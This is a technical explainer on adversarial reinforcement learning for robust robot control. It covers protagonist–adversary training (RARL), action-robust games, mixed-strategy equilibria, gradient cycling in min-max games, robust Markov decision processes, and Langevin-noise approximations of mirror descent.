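# Gradient noise and mixed-strategy equilibria in adversarial reinforcement learning

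## What is adversarial training of a control policy, and what is a mixed strategy?

Adversarial reinforcement learning trains automatic controllers to be robust. In a simulator, one program, the protagonist, learns a task such as walking, while another, the adversary, learns to disturb it. A controller trained this way should also cope better with a slippery floor or a heavier load. Both programs usually learn by following gradients, which amounts to searching for a single best controller facing a single worst opponent. Such a pair may not exist, and even if it does, training may circle around it without reaching it. Since 2018, some researchers have therefore added random noise to both players' updates, so that training produces a probability distribution over controllers and another over opponents, known in game theory as mixed strategies.

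### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy is a rule that turns the current state of a system (the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, say) into an action (the torques of its motors). The rule is nowadays a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters. After every action the simulator returns a reward, a number that the designer has defined so that it is high when the task goes well. The return adds up the rewards from a given moment onwards and gives later ones less weight:

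G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the controller takes 15 steps to earn it and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting favours policies that reach the goal sooner, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Because the simulator and many policies involve randomness, training aims to maximize the expected return.

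Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a number of episodes, use those episodes to estimate how the expected return changes with each parameter, and move all the parameters a small step in the direction that increases it. They compute the estimate by multiplying each episode's return by the gradient of the log-probabilities of its actions. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the step makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable.

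This procedure does not prepare the policy for a world that differs from the simulator. A walking robot trained at only one value of floor friction may fall over at another.

### The game between protagonist and adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating every such difference as an extra force. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push at the points of contact against the direction of motion. The idea comes from H∞ control, in which engineers design controllers for the worst disturbance within some bound. A policy that withstands all extra forces should also withstand errors in the simulator. Nobody can try all forces, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second policy to find the harmful ones.

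The mathematical frame is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step both players observe the same state and choose their actions at the same moment. The next state and the reward depend on both actions, and whatever the protagonist gains the adversary loses. With θ for the protagonist's parameters and ω for the adversary's, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, write the payoff as

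J(θ, ω) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

the protagonist's expected return when these two policies meet. The protagonist's training raises J and the adversary's training lowers it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case of an adversary without any power.

In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), the adversary can act on the robot in ways the protagonist cannot. Pinto and colleagues preferred this to an adversary that shares the protagonist's controls, which they compare to a driving instructor fighting a pupil for the wheel. They also preferred to use knowledge of the robot to choose where the adversary attacks. The table lists their five simulated robots, where the adversary pushes each one, and the average reward of each method's best policy when nothing disturbs the robot.

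| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Best policy, no adversary in training | Best policy, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Training alternates between improving the protagonist for some iterations while the adversary is frozen and improving the adversary while the protagonist is frozen. Each phase is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so a standard optimiser can handle it. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that trains against a fixed opponent may merely adapt to that opponent's behaviour. The designer must also choose the adversary's strength carefully. Pinto and colleagues warn that very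 large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent the protagonist from doing the task at all.

The best policies in the table are modest evidence for RARL, with gains on two robots and slight losses on two others. Its average results and its performance under changed conditions are stronger evidence. Over 50 training runs per task, RARL had the higher mean reward on all four of the harder robots. When Pinto and colleagues changed the friction or the robot's mass after training, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward and the RARL policies lost less. They also trained a new adversary against each finished policy, and RARL again did better, although its policies had an advantage because they had met similar adversaries in training. Pinto and colleagues report that the adversaries learned disturbances that agreed with human intuition. The pendulum's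 adversary, for example, pushed in the direction of travel when the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the protagonist could have steadied the pole by slowing the cart. These experiments compare rewards and do not show how close the two players had come to an equilibrium.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this set-up a dominant paradigm but also describes how it goes wrong. In the paper's walking task, an unrestrained adversary kept knocking the protagonist into states with a low torso and almost no forward speed, from which it could learn little. Wu and colleagues describe the problem to introduce their own remedy, but the complaint is common. *UACER* (2025), which presents another variant of RARL, attributes instability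 to the alternating procedure itself.

### Disturbing the action itself

RARL needs a simulator in which the designer can apply forces at will. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) avoids this by letting the adversary interfere only with the protagonist's action. It defines two such games, which differ in how the adversary interferes. Both depend on a number δ between 0 and 1 (α in the paper's notation), and both reduce to the ordinary problem at δ = 0.

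The noisy-action game, or NR-MDP, blends the two actions at every step. If the protagonist chooses a and the adversary chooses a′, the robot executes

(1 − δ)a + δa′.

The abbreviation stands for noisy action robust Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual formal name for a control problem with states, actions and rewards. The blend must itself be a permissible action, which holds when the set of actions is convex, as it normally is for motor torques.

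In the probabilistic game, or PR-MDP, the robot executes the protagonist's action with probability 1 − δ and the adversary's action instead with probability δ.

Suppose a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, δ is 0.1, the protagonist chooses 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1. In the noisy-action game, the motor receives 0.35 every time. In the probabilistic game, it receives 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, which gives the same average torque. Tessler and colleagues associate the probabilistic game with abrupt events, such as a sudden push, and the noisy-action game with a constant interfering force, such as the drag of additional weight. The games also differ in whether the protagonist ever needs to randomise, which the next section discusses.

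### Equilibrium, and what randomising adds

In any of these games it matters who has to commit first. Suppose the protagonist fixes θ and the adversary then picks the most harmful ω. The best result the protagonist can secure is the max-min,

max over θ of min over ω of J(θ, ω).

If the adversary has to commit first, the two operations swap order and the result is the min-max. Replying to a known choice is never a disadvantage, so the max-min cannot exceed the min-max. When they are equal, that number is the value of the game.

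One fixed choice of parameters is a pure strategy. A pair (θ*, ω*) is a pure Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing alone:

J(θ, ω*) ≤ J(θ*, ω*) ≤ J(θ*, ω) for every θ and every ω.

If such a pair exists, the max-min and the min-max are equal, and J(θ*, ω*) is the value of the game. Robustness depends on the right-hand inequality, which means that no adversary within the game can push the protagonist's return below this value.

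Matching pennies is the simplest game without a pure equilibrium. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. The protagonist wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Protagonist: tails | −1 | +1 |

In every cell, one of the players would do better by turning their coin over. The max-min is −1, because an adversary who knows which face the protagonist shows will show the other. The min-max is +1, because a protagonist who knows the adversary's face will match it. If the protagonist shows heads with probability p and the adversary shows heads with probability q, the expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). At p = ½ the payoff is 0 whatever the adversary does, and at q = ½ it is 0 whatever the protagonist does. The pair p = q = ½ is therefore a mixed Nash equilibrium, and the value of the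 game is 0. Randomising raises the payoff that the protagonist can guarantee from −1 to 0, even if the adversary knows the probabilities, as long as it cannot see the coin.

For trained policies, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over parameters. The protagonist draws θ from a distribution p, the adversary draws ω from a distribution q, and the payoff is the average of J(θ, ω) over both draws. This differs from a stochastic policy, which draws a new action at every step. A walker with a mixed strategy would pick one of several gaits and keep to it, while one with a stochastic policy can vary its movements from moment to moment.

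The distinction affects what the existence theorems guarantee. Wu and colleagues note that a zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium, and Pinto and colleagues likewise relied on earlier work for the equality of max-min and min-max. These results assume that each player can use any stochastic policy. A neural network of a given size can represent only some of these policies, and J is generally neither concave in θ nor convex in ω, so an equilibrium in the parameters may not exist. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, make the same point about generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

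The difficulty disappears with distributions over parameters if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and the payoffs are continuous. Glicksberg (1952) proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* that a mixed equilibrium always exists under these conditions. (The theorem also requires the sets to be Hausdorff, a technical property that sets of ordinary lists of numbers always have.) In zero-sum games, max-min therefore equals min-max over mixed strategies. The proof uses the sets of best replies to each pair of mixed strategies. Any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so these sets are convex, and a fixed-point theorem then gives a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other.

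For network parameters, compact means that the permitted set is bounded and includes its boundary, as when every weight must lie between −10 and 10, inclusive. Without a bound, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if the payoff is x − y and both players may choose any number, each can always do better by choosing a larger one, so there is no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Continuity means that a small change in the weights changes the expected return only slightly. Without continuity, some games on bounded sets have no value even in mixed strategies. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem does not provide a method for finding the equilibrium or limit how many different policies the mixture may need.

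### Why gradient training can circle

Even when a pure equilibrium exists, gradient training may fail to reach it. Matching pennies supplies the example. Writing x for 2p − 1 and y for 2q − 1 turns the expected payoff into

f(x, y) = xy,

which has its equilibrium at x = y = 0. Let x and y now be any real numbers, with the protagonist choosing x to raise f and the adversary choosing y to lower it. The slope of f in x is y, and its slope in y is x. Under gradient ascent-descent with step size η, the protagonist therefore adds ηy to x, while the adversary subtracts ηx from y. As long as y is positive, x grows. Once x is positive, y falls, and eventually turns negative, at which point x starts to fall as well. The two players chase each other around the origin.

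With infinitely small steps the path is an exact circle:

x(t) = x(0) cos t + y(0) sin t,
y(t) = y(0) cos t − x(0) sin t.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, derives this orbit with the roles of x and y exchanged. Training stays for ever at the distance from equilibrium at which it began. Steps of finite size make matters worse if both players move at once. The new squared distance is

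(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so with η = 0.1 it grows by 1 per cent at every step, and after 100 steps it is 2.7 times what it was. The path is an outward spiral.

If the players alternate, with the adversary reacting to the protagonist's new x instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² + ηxy stays constant. For small steps, this keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium, so they no longer diverge but still don't converge. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) extends the comparison to bilinear games in general, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. It shows that plain gradient steps diverge when the players move simultaneously and settle into a cycle when they alternate.

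Gidel and colleagues stress that none of this comes from randomness in the gradients, and this example can be fixed without randomness. One remedy is extrapolation, in which each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. In the xy game this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, so the spiral turns inwards. Another remedy is to average all the positions. Gidel and colleagues show that when the players alternate, this average approaches the equilibrium, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, though with simultaneous moves the average diverges too. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of the same order for averaged play in bilinear games with constrained strategies, if the step is small and some equilibrium gives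 every action a positive probability.

The payoff J is not bilinear in the weights θ and ω of two neural networks, and averaging the weights of two good policies can produce a bad one. But if each player chooses a distribution over its weights, the average of J is linear in each distribution, so the payoff is bilinear again. In the xy game, for example, any two distributions with mean zero form a mixed equilibrium, including those obtained by spreading each player's positions evenly around the circle.

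*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) proposed searching for such distributions when training GANs, and Kamalaruban and colleagues applied the idea to robust control. They proposed adding random noise to every update of both the protagonist and the adversary, so that the parameters keep moving and training draws samples from a mixed equilibrium.

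## When does a robust control task call for a randomised policy?

Training towards a mixed strategy is worthwhile only if some mixture guarantees a higher return than the best single policy, which depends on the task. Tessler and colleagues proved that their probabilistic game always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the noisy-action game can require a stochastic one. Their proofs concern stochastic policies, which draw a new action at every step. A mixed strategy over network parameters can give a different result if the adversary remembers what it has seen.

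### Why the two action games differ

Write Q(s, u) for the expected return if the robot executes action u in state s and both players then follow their equilibrium policies. In the probabilistic game, where the adversary's action b replaces the protagonist's action a with probability δ, the expected return is

(1 − δ)Q(s, a) + δQ(s, b).

Each player controls one term and cannot touch the other. The value of the state is

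V(s) = (1 − δ) max over a of Q(s, a) + δ min over b of Q(s, b).

An average of several values of Q cannot exceed the largest of them, so the protagonist gains nothing by randomising. Tessler and colleagues showed in their Proposition 1 that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and that the max-min equals the min-max even when both players are restricted to such policies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved the same in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* for tasks with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. The optimal policy still differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning, because Q accounts for the adversary's later interventions. For example, a robot on a ledge would walk further from the edge if an adversary might take over at any step.

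In the noisy-action game the expected return is Q(s, (1 − δ)a + δb), a single term that contains both actions. The most harmful b now depends on a, so an adversary that can predict a can choose b to exploit it. Proposition 4 states that in some noisy-action games, though not necessarily all, the best stochastic policy guarantees a strictly higher expected return than any deterministic one.

The separation also makes the probabilistic game easier to solve. Tessler and colleagues alternate between finding the protagonist's best reply to the current adversary and shifting the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards the action with the lowest Q in each state. If both steps are exact, each round multiplies the largest error in the value by at most 1 − η + γη, which is below 1. In the noisy-action game, updating the adversary would mean solving a small game, like matching pennies, in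 every state.

### An example with a single state

Tessler and colleagues prove Proposition 4 with a single-state task. The players choose a and b between −1 and 1, the robot executes u = (1 − δ)a + δb, and the reward is u². Because the state never changes, it is enough to study one step. Let δ = 0.1.

Suppose first that the protagonist must pick one action and the adversary knows it. If the protagonist plays a = 1, the adversary plays −1, which gives u = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a reward of 0.64. The action a = −1 does equally well by symmetry. Actions of smaller magnitude do worse, and if a lies between −1/9 and 1/9, the adversary can cancel it. The best reward a deterministic policy can guarantee is therefore 0.64.

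If the adversary has to commit first, its best choice is b = 0, because any other b helps the protagonist, who will push in the same direction. Against b = 0 the protagonist plays 1 or −1 and earns 0.81. The max-min over single actions is 0.64 and the min-max is 0.81, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

Now let the protagonist play +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then a² is always 1 and the average of a is 0, so the expected reward is

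E[u²] = 0.81 E[a²] + 0.18 b E[a] + 0.01b² = 0.81 + 0.01b².

The adversary's best reply is b = 0, which leaves the protagonist with 0.81. The protagonist cannot get more, because b = 0 limits every action to 0.81 or less, so the value of the game is 0.81. Only the protagonist has to randomise, since the adversary's equilibrium strategy is to do nothing (b = 0).

For general δ, the randomised policy guarantees (1 − δ)². The deterministic policy guarantees (1 − 2δ)² for δ up to 0.5 and zero for larger δ.

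| δ | Best single action | +1 or −1 with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The coin need not be exactly fair. At δ = 0.1, playing +1 with probability 0.55 still guarantees 0.802, and with probability 0.6 it guarantees 0.784. But averaging the two actions would remove the benefit, because the average is 0 and the adversary can cancel it.

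In the probabilistic game with the same reward, the expected payoff is 0.9a² + 0.1b². It lacks the ab term that the adversary used against a predictable protagonist. Playing a = 1 every time guarantees 0.9, and no mixture can guarantee more.

The 0.81 is an average over the coin's two outcomes. If the adversary plays −1, the protagonist earns 0.64 when the coin gives +1 and 1 when it gives −1. For a user who cares about the worst single run, the mixture gives no more protection than the fixed action.

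### Rewards that favour a compromise

The squared reward is unusual for a control task because it is high for large actions in either direction and low for actions in between. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not go through the middle, faces a similar problem. Many control tasks have rewards with the opposite shape. If Q is concave in the executed action, replacing a random action with its mean never lowers the expected return, whatever the adversary does, so the protagonist has no need to randomise.

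A protagonist may need to train against a mixture of adversaries even when its own best policy is deterministic. Suppose the reward in the example is changed to −u². The protagonist's best policy is then a = 0, which loses at most 0.01, but the adversary must randomise between +1 and −1. If the adversary always played +1, the protagonist would learn a = −1/9 and cancel the disturbance. The protagonist would then lose 0.04, four times the equilibrium loss, if the adversary switched to −1.

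Neither player has to randomise in the classical case of a linear system with a quadratic cost, provided that disturbances are expensive enough. In H∞ control the adversary can push as hard as it likes but pays for the energy it uses. Consider one step of a system at position x. The protagonist pushes by u and the adversary by w, and the protagonist tries to minimise

(x + u + w)² + u² − λw²,

where λ is the price of disturbance. The cost is convex in u. It is concave in w if λ is greater than 1, and then there is a single saddle point. At λ = 3, for instance, the protagonist plays u = −0.6x, the adversary plays w = 0.2x, and the cost is 0.6x². Neither can do better alone. If λ is below 1, the adversary can raise the cost without limit by pushing harder, and no randomising by the protagonist prevents it.

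Over many steps, the penalty λ on the disturbance must be higher, because a disturbance now also does harm later. If the task never ends and the objective at each step is x² + u² − λw² without discounting, the threshold rises from 1 to 2. Başar and Bernhard's monograph *H-infinity Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* treats the general problem. If λ exceeds a critical value (the H∞ condition for a pure saddle point) and standard technical conditions hold, both players have equilibrium policies that are fixed linear functions of the state.

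*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) studies the cost as a function of the two players' linear policies. The cost is neither convex in one policy nor concave in the other, yet the paper shows that a stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. It also proves that three nested-gradient methods, in which one player's optimisation runs inside the other's, converge to that equilibrium. A mixture of policies should therefore add little in a task with nearly linear dynamics and a nearly quadratic cost, such as holding a pole near upright. The case for mixing is more plausible when a task involves contacts with the ground or a choice between separate routes.

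### What the adversary knows

As in matching pennies, the guarantee of 0.81 holds only if the adversary cannot see the drawn action before it replies. If it can, it plays −1 against +1 and +1 against −1, and the reward falls back to 0.64. More generally, when the adversary can answer each action separately, a randomised policy's expected return is an average of the actions' worst cases, so the protagonist does at least as well by always playing the action with the best worst case. In the probabilistic game, seeing the action does not help the adversary, because its most harmful reply is always the same.

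If the protagonist's network is deterministic, an adversary in training can learn to predict the protagonist's action from the state, so it does not need to see the action. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks in both games and acknowledge that this is suboptimal in the noisy-action game.

The same distinction arises in robust Markov decision processes, which have no second player. The designer knows only that the probabilities with which actions lead to new states belong to some set, and wants the policy whose return under the worst member of the set is highest. The set is sa-rectangular if the worst case can be picked separately for every pair of state and action, and a deterministic policy is then always enough. It is s-rectangular if the worst case can be picked separately for every state, though the effects of different actions in that state may be linked. *Robust Markov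 Decision Process* (2018) recounts a 2013 proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that an s-rectangular problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state but may have to be random.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example that can be pictured as a robot trying to leave a room with two doors. The reward is 1 for leaving by door 1 and 2 for leaving by door 2. Door 1 opens with probability p and door 2 with probability 1 − p, and nature chooses p to minimise the robot's return. If the door it tries stays shut, the robot tries again, with a discount factor of ½. A robot that always tries the same door can end up with a return of zero, because nature can keep that door shut, but nature cannot keep both shut. If the robot tries door 1 with probability x, its return is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when only door 2 opens and 2x/(1 + x) when only door 1 opens.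 The two are equal at x = √3 − 1, about 0.73, which guarantees a return of about 0.85.

If the set is sa-rectangular instead, nature chooses a separate probability for each door. It shuts both, and every policy earns zero. Deterministic policies already guaranteed only zero, so the change just removes the advantage of randomising. An engineer who adopts sa-rectangular sets because they are easy to compute with may therefore get a simple deterministic policy by assuming an adversary stronger than the real one.

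Grand-Clément shows that, when an adversary can change the dynamics at every step, an sa-rectangular set corresponds to an adversary that sees the action before it moves, and an s-rectangular set to one that sees the state but not the action. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning and the noisy-action game, the players choose simultaneously, so randomising can help. Whether this matches the real disturbance depends on the physics. A gust of wind does not depend on the torque that the controller is about to apply, whereas a worn gear may slip precisely when the torque is high.

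Even where randomising helps, the policy may need to mix only a few actions. Grand-Clément proves that in a convex s-rectangular problem with finitely many actions, the policy never has to mix more than d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the number of independent directions in which the disturbance there can vary. In the doors example, only the probability p varies, so d = 1 and two actions suffice. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) also cites work by Li and Shapiro, who use saddle points to characterise when certain robust problems have deterministic solutions.

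### When the history matters

Friction and mass usually stay the same throughout an episode, so a protagonist with a memory can infer them, and this can help more than randomising. In another example from Grand-Clément, the robot repeatedly returns to a junction where one action leads to a good state, with reward 1, and the other to a bad state, with reward 0. Nature chooses which action is the good one before the start, and the choice stays fixed. The table gives the guaranteed return at a discount factor of 0.9.

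| | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every visit | 0 | 2.37 |
| Rule that uses the history | 3.84 | 4.29 |

The best policy chooses its action by coin toss only on the first visit. It then sees where that action leads and takes the good action on every later visit.

Memory no longer helps here if nature can also make both actions equally likely to succeed, because the first visit then reveals nothing useful. The guarantee falls to 2.37. The result of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem needs a convex set, one that contains all weighted averages of its members, because convexity gives nature such options. For sets without a rectangular structure, the optimal policy may have to be both random and dependent on the history, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

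Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary choose new dynamics for every episode. In their example, five episodes alternate between two sets of dynamics. The best policy without memory has an average loss of 2/5, while the best policy with memory has an average loss of zero. Their learning algorithm approaches the performance of the best policy with memory as episodes accumulate, but its bound on the total shortfall grows exponentially with the length of an episode. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

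### One draw per episode or one per step

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall, meaning one that remembers everything it has observed and done, can replace any mixed strategy (a mixture of policies) with a stochastic policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes against every opponent, and vice versa.

To convert a mixture into a stochastic policy, the player asks at each step how likely it is, given its own actions so far, that it would have drawn each policy in the mixture. If wᵢ(h) is this probability for policy i after the history h, the player chooses action a with probability

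w₁(h)π₁(a | h) + w₂(h)π₂(a | h) + …,

where πᵢ(a | h) is the probability that policy i would choose a. Suppose the mixture consists of "always +1" and "always −1" in equal parts. The equivalent stochastic policy tosses a coin at the first step and then repeats whatever it did, so it needs to remember its first action.

Networks that receive only the current state usually lack this memory, so the equivalence can fail. For example, suppose a robot must move left twice or right twice to get past an obstacle, and an adversary has blocked one side in advance. A mixture of "left, left" and "right, right" succeeds half the time. A robot that tosses a coin for each move, and cannot tell from its state what the first move was, succeeds only a quarter of the time. If the state records its position after the first move, the robot can repeat that move and also succeed half the time.

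In the squared-reward game the advantage can go the other way. Over 100 undiscounted steps at δ = 0.1, tossing a fresh coin at every step and tossing a single coin at the start both guarantee an average of 0.81 against an adversary that has no memory. An adversary that remembers the executed actions can work out a from u after the first step, because it knows its own b. The fresh coin still guarantees 0.81, because past tosses do not predict the next one. The single coin guarantees 0.81 at the first step and 0.64 at each of the other 99, an average of 0.642, which is hardly better than playing +1 throughout.

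This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem, because the fresh coin is also equivalent to a mixture over all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of +1 and −1. A mixture of two networks that each repeat one action cannot reproduce it, but a single network that outputs the probabilities of +1 and −1 can do so with one fixed θ. A pure strategy in the parameters then achieves the value of the game, so a distribution over θ is unnecessary.

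An adversary may not need memory to identify which policy the agent drew. If a walker picks one of two gaits at the start, its joint angles and speeds will probably soon reveal its choice, and an adversary that observes the state can respond. Hiding the choice matters less when the real disturbance is a heavier load or a slippery floor, because neither responds to the gait.

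## How does noise in the gradient updates approximate a mixed strategy?

A mixture over network weights is a probability distribution in thousands of dimensions, which a computer cannot store or update exactly. Hsieh and colleagues took an algorithm that provably finds mixed equilibria in small games, extended it to continuous sets of strategies, and then replaced each distribution with an approximation that needs little enough computation to train neural networks. Their convergence proofs cover only the algorithm without these approximations. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained simulated robots with the approximate version, called MixedNE-LD.

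### A game over distributions

In a game with finitely many pure strategies, such as matching pennies, a mixed strategy is a list of probabilities. With network parameters the lists become densities p(θ) and q(ω), and the expected payoff is

J(p, q) = ∫∫ p(θ) q(ω) J(θ, ω) dθ dω.

Because this payoff is linear in each distribution, methods for finite games carry over, with integrals in place of sums.

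J(θ, q) denotes the average payoff of θ against an adversary drawn from q, and J(p, ω) denotes the average payoff when ω meets a protagonist drawn from p. These averages serve as gradients in the new game, because if the protagonist moves a little probability from one θ to another, its expected payoff changes by that probability times the difference in J(θ, q) between the two.

### Mirror descent

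Entropic mirror descent, the algorithm that Hsieh and colleagues extended, shifts probability towards strategies with higher average payoffs. In each round it multiplies the probability of every pure strategy by the exponential of η times its average payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the adversary in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6. The protagonist's average payoff is then 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. With η = 1, one round raises the protagonist's probability of showing heads from 0.5 to 0.60.

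For densities the rule is

pₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ pₜ(θ) exp(η J(θ, qₜ)),
qₜ₊₁(ω) ∝ qₜ(ω) exp(−η J(pₜ, ω)),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its integral. If both players start from uniform distributions, applying the rule repeatedly gives

pₜ(θ) ∝ exp(η [J(θ, q₁) + J(θ, q₂) + … + J(θ, qₜ₋₁)]).

The density of each θ is proportional to the exponential of the total payoff it would have received against all earlier adversaries. As the number of adversaries grows, small differences in average payoff produce large differences in probability.

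The squared-reward game from the previous section shows the rule at work. The robot executes 0.9a + 0.1b, the reward is the square of that, and the action itself is the parameter. Both players start from the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. By symmetry the average of b stays at 0, so the term in ab drops out of the protagonist's average payoff, and

pₜ(a) ∝ exp(0.81 η(t − 1) a²).

Probability accumulates at the two ends, and the average of a stays at 0. The adversary's best reply is therefore b = 0, and the guaranteed reward is 0.81 times the average of a².

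| η(t − 1) | Average of a² | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The guarantee approaches 0.81, the value of the game, whereas the best single action guarantees 0.64.

In other games, the latest distributions may not converge. In matching pennies, each round raises the protagonist's log-odds of heads by 2η(2q − 1) and lowers the adversary's by 2η(2p − 1). Near the equilibrium, these updates match simultaneous gradient steps in the xy game, so the distributions spiral outward in the same way. Mirror descent's guarantees therefore apply to p̄ and q̄, the averages of the distributions over all T rounds.

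### How fast the ideal algorithm converges

Hsieh and colleagues proved that, with a suitable η, J(p̄, q̄) differs from the value of the game by at most

M √(D/T).

Here M bounds the absolute value of the average payoffs, and D is the relative entropy of the equilibrium with respect to the starting distributions, summed over the two players. D measures how much the players must concentrate their initial distributions to reach the equilibrium. The error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2).

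A refinement called mirror-prox reduces the error to at most LD/(4T), where L is a constant no larger than the largest absolute payoff. It applies extrapolation, the trial-step remedy for the xy game, to whole distributions. This T^(−1) rate requires exact payoffs. In reinforcement learning, players have unbiased estimates at best, and with such estimates the expected error of both algorithms decreases at the rate T^(−1/2).

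For neural networks, D can be very large. Suppose that each player has 5,000 weights, that the starting distribution is uniform between −10 and 10, and that the equilibrium spreads each weight evenly over an interval of width 0.2. Each weight then contributes log 100, or 4.6, so D is about 46,000. The bound for mirror descent guarantees an error below 1 per cent of M only after 460 million rounds. The bound for mirror-prox, with L equal to M, guarantees the same error after 1.2 million. Each round updates two complete distributions over 5,000 weights.

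If the equilibrium consists of a few separate policies, such as the actions +1 and −1 in the squared-reward game, D is infinite and the bound is uninformative. The argument works if we instead compare p̄ with a slightly blurred equilibrium, but this introduces a small loss in payoff and a logarithmic factor in the rate.

There is also a weakness in how Hsieh and colleagues state their result, because a payoff close to the value of the game does not imply strategies close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, a protagonist that always shows heads earns exactly 0 against a fair coin, yet an adversary that adapts can push it down to −1. A better measure is the Nikaidô–Isoda error, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies:

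max over p′ of J(p′, q) − min over q′ of J(p, q′).

The inequality behind the theorem holds for any comparison strategy with finite relative entropy, so it can also bound this error. Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2024), in *Mirror Descent-Ascent for mean-field min-max problems*, state their rates directly in terms of this error, which after N rounds is of order N^(−1/2) if the players update simultaneously and N^(−2/3) if they alternate. These results also concern exact updates of whole distributions.

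### Sampling with Langevin noise

The formula for pₜ gives its shape but not its normalising constant, which is an integral over all the weights. Langevin dynamics draws samples without that constant, because it uses only the gradient of the log density. To sample z from a density that is high where some function g is low, it repeats

z ← z − η∇g(z) + √(2η) ε ξ,

where ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. Without the last term this is gradient descent on g.

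To find the distribution that the update produces, let the steps become infinitely small. The density ρ of z then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇g + ε²∇ρ).

The gradient term carries probability downhill and the noise term spreads it out. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere:

ρ∇g + ε²∇ρ = 0, so ∇ log ρ = −∇g/ε², so ρ(z) ∝ exp(−g(z)/ε²).

The temperature is therefore τ = ε². *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) writes the noise as √(2τη) ξ and gives the same density, exp(−g/τ). Hsieh et al. and Kamalaruban et al. both introduce the update with ε as a sampler for exp(−g), which is correct only when ε = 1, but their experiments used values of 0.01 or less. At ε = 0.01 the temperature is 0.0001, so the distribution is far narrower than exp(−g). If g is minus the return, a policy whose return is higher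 by 0.001 has a density 22,000 times as high.

The steps must also be small. For g(z) = z²/2, the exact variance is ε², but the update with step size η produces ε²/(1 − η/2). At η = 0.1, this is about 5 per cent too large.

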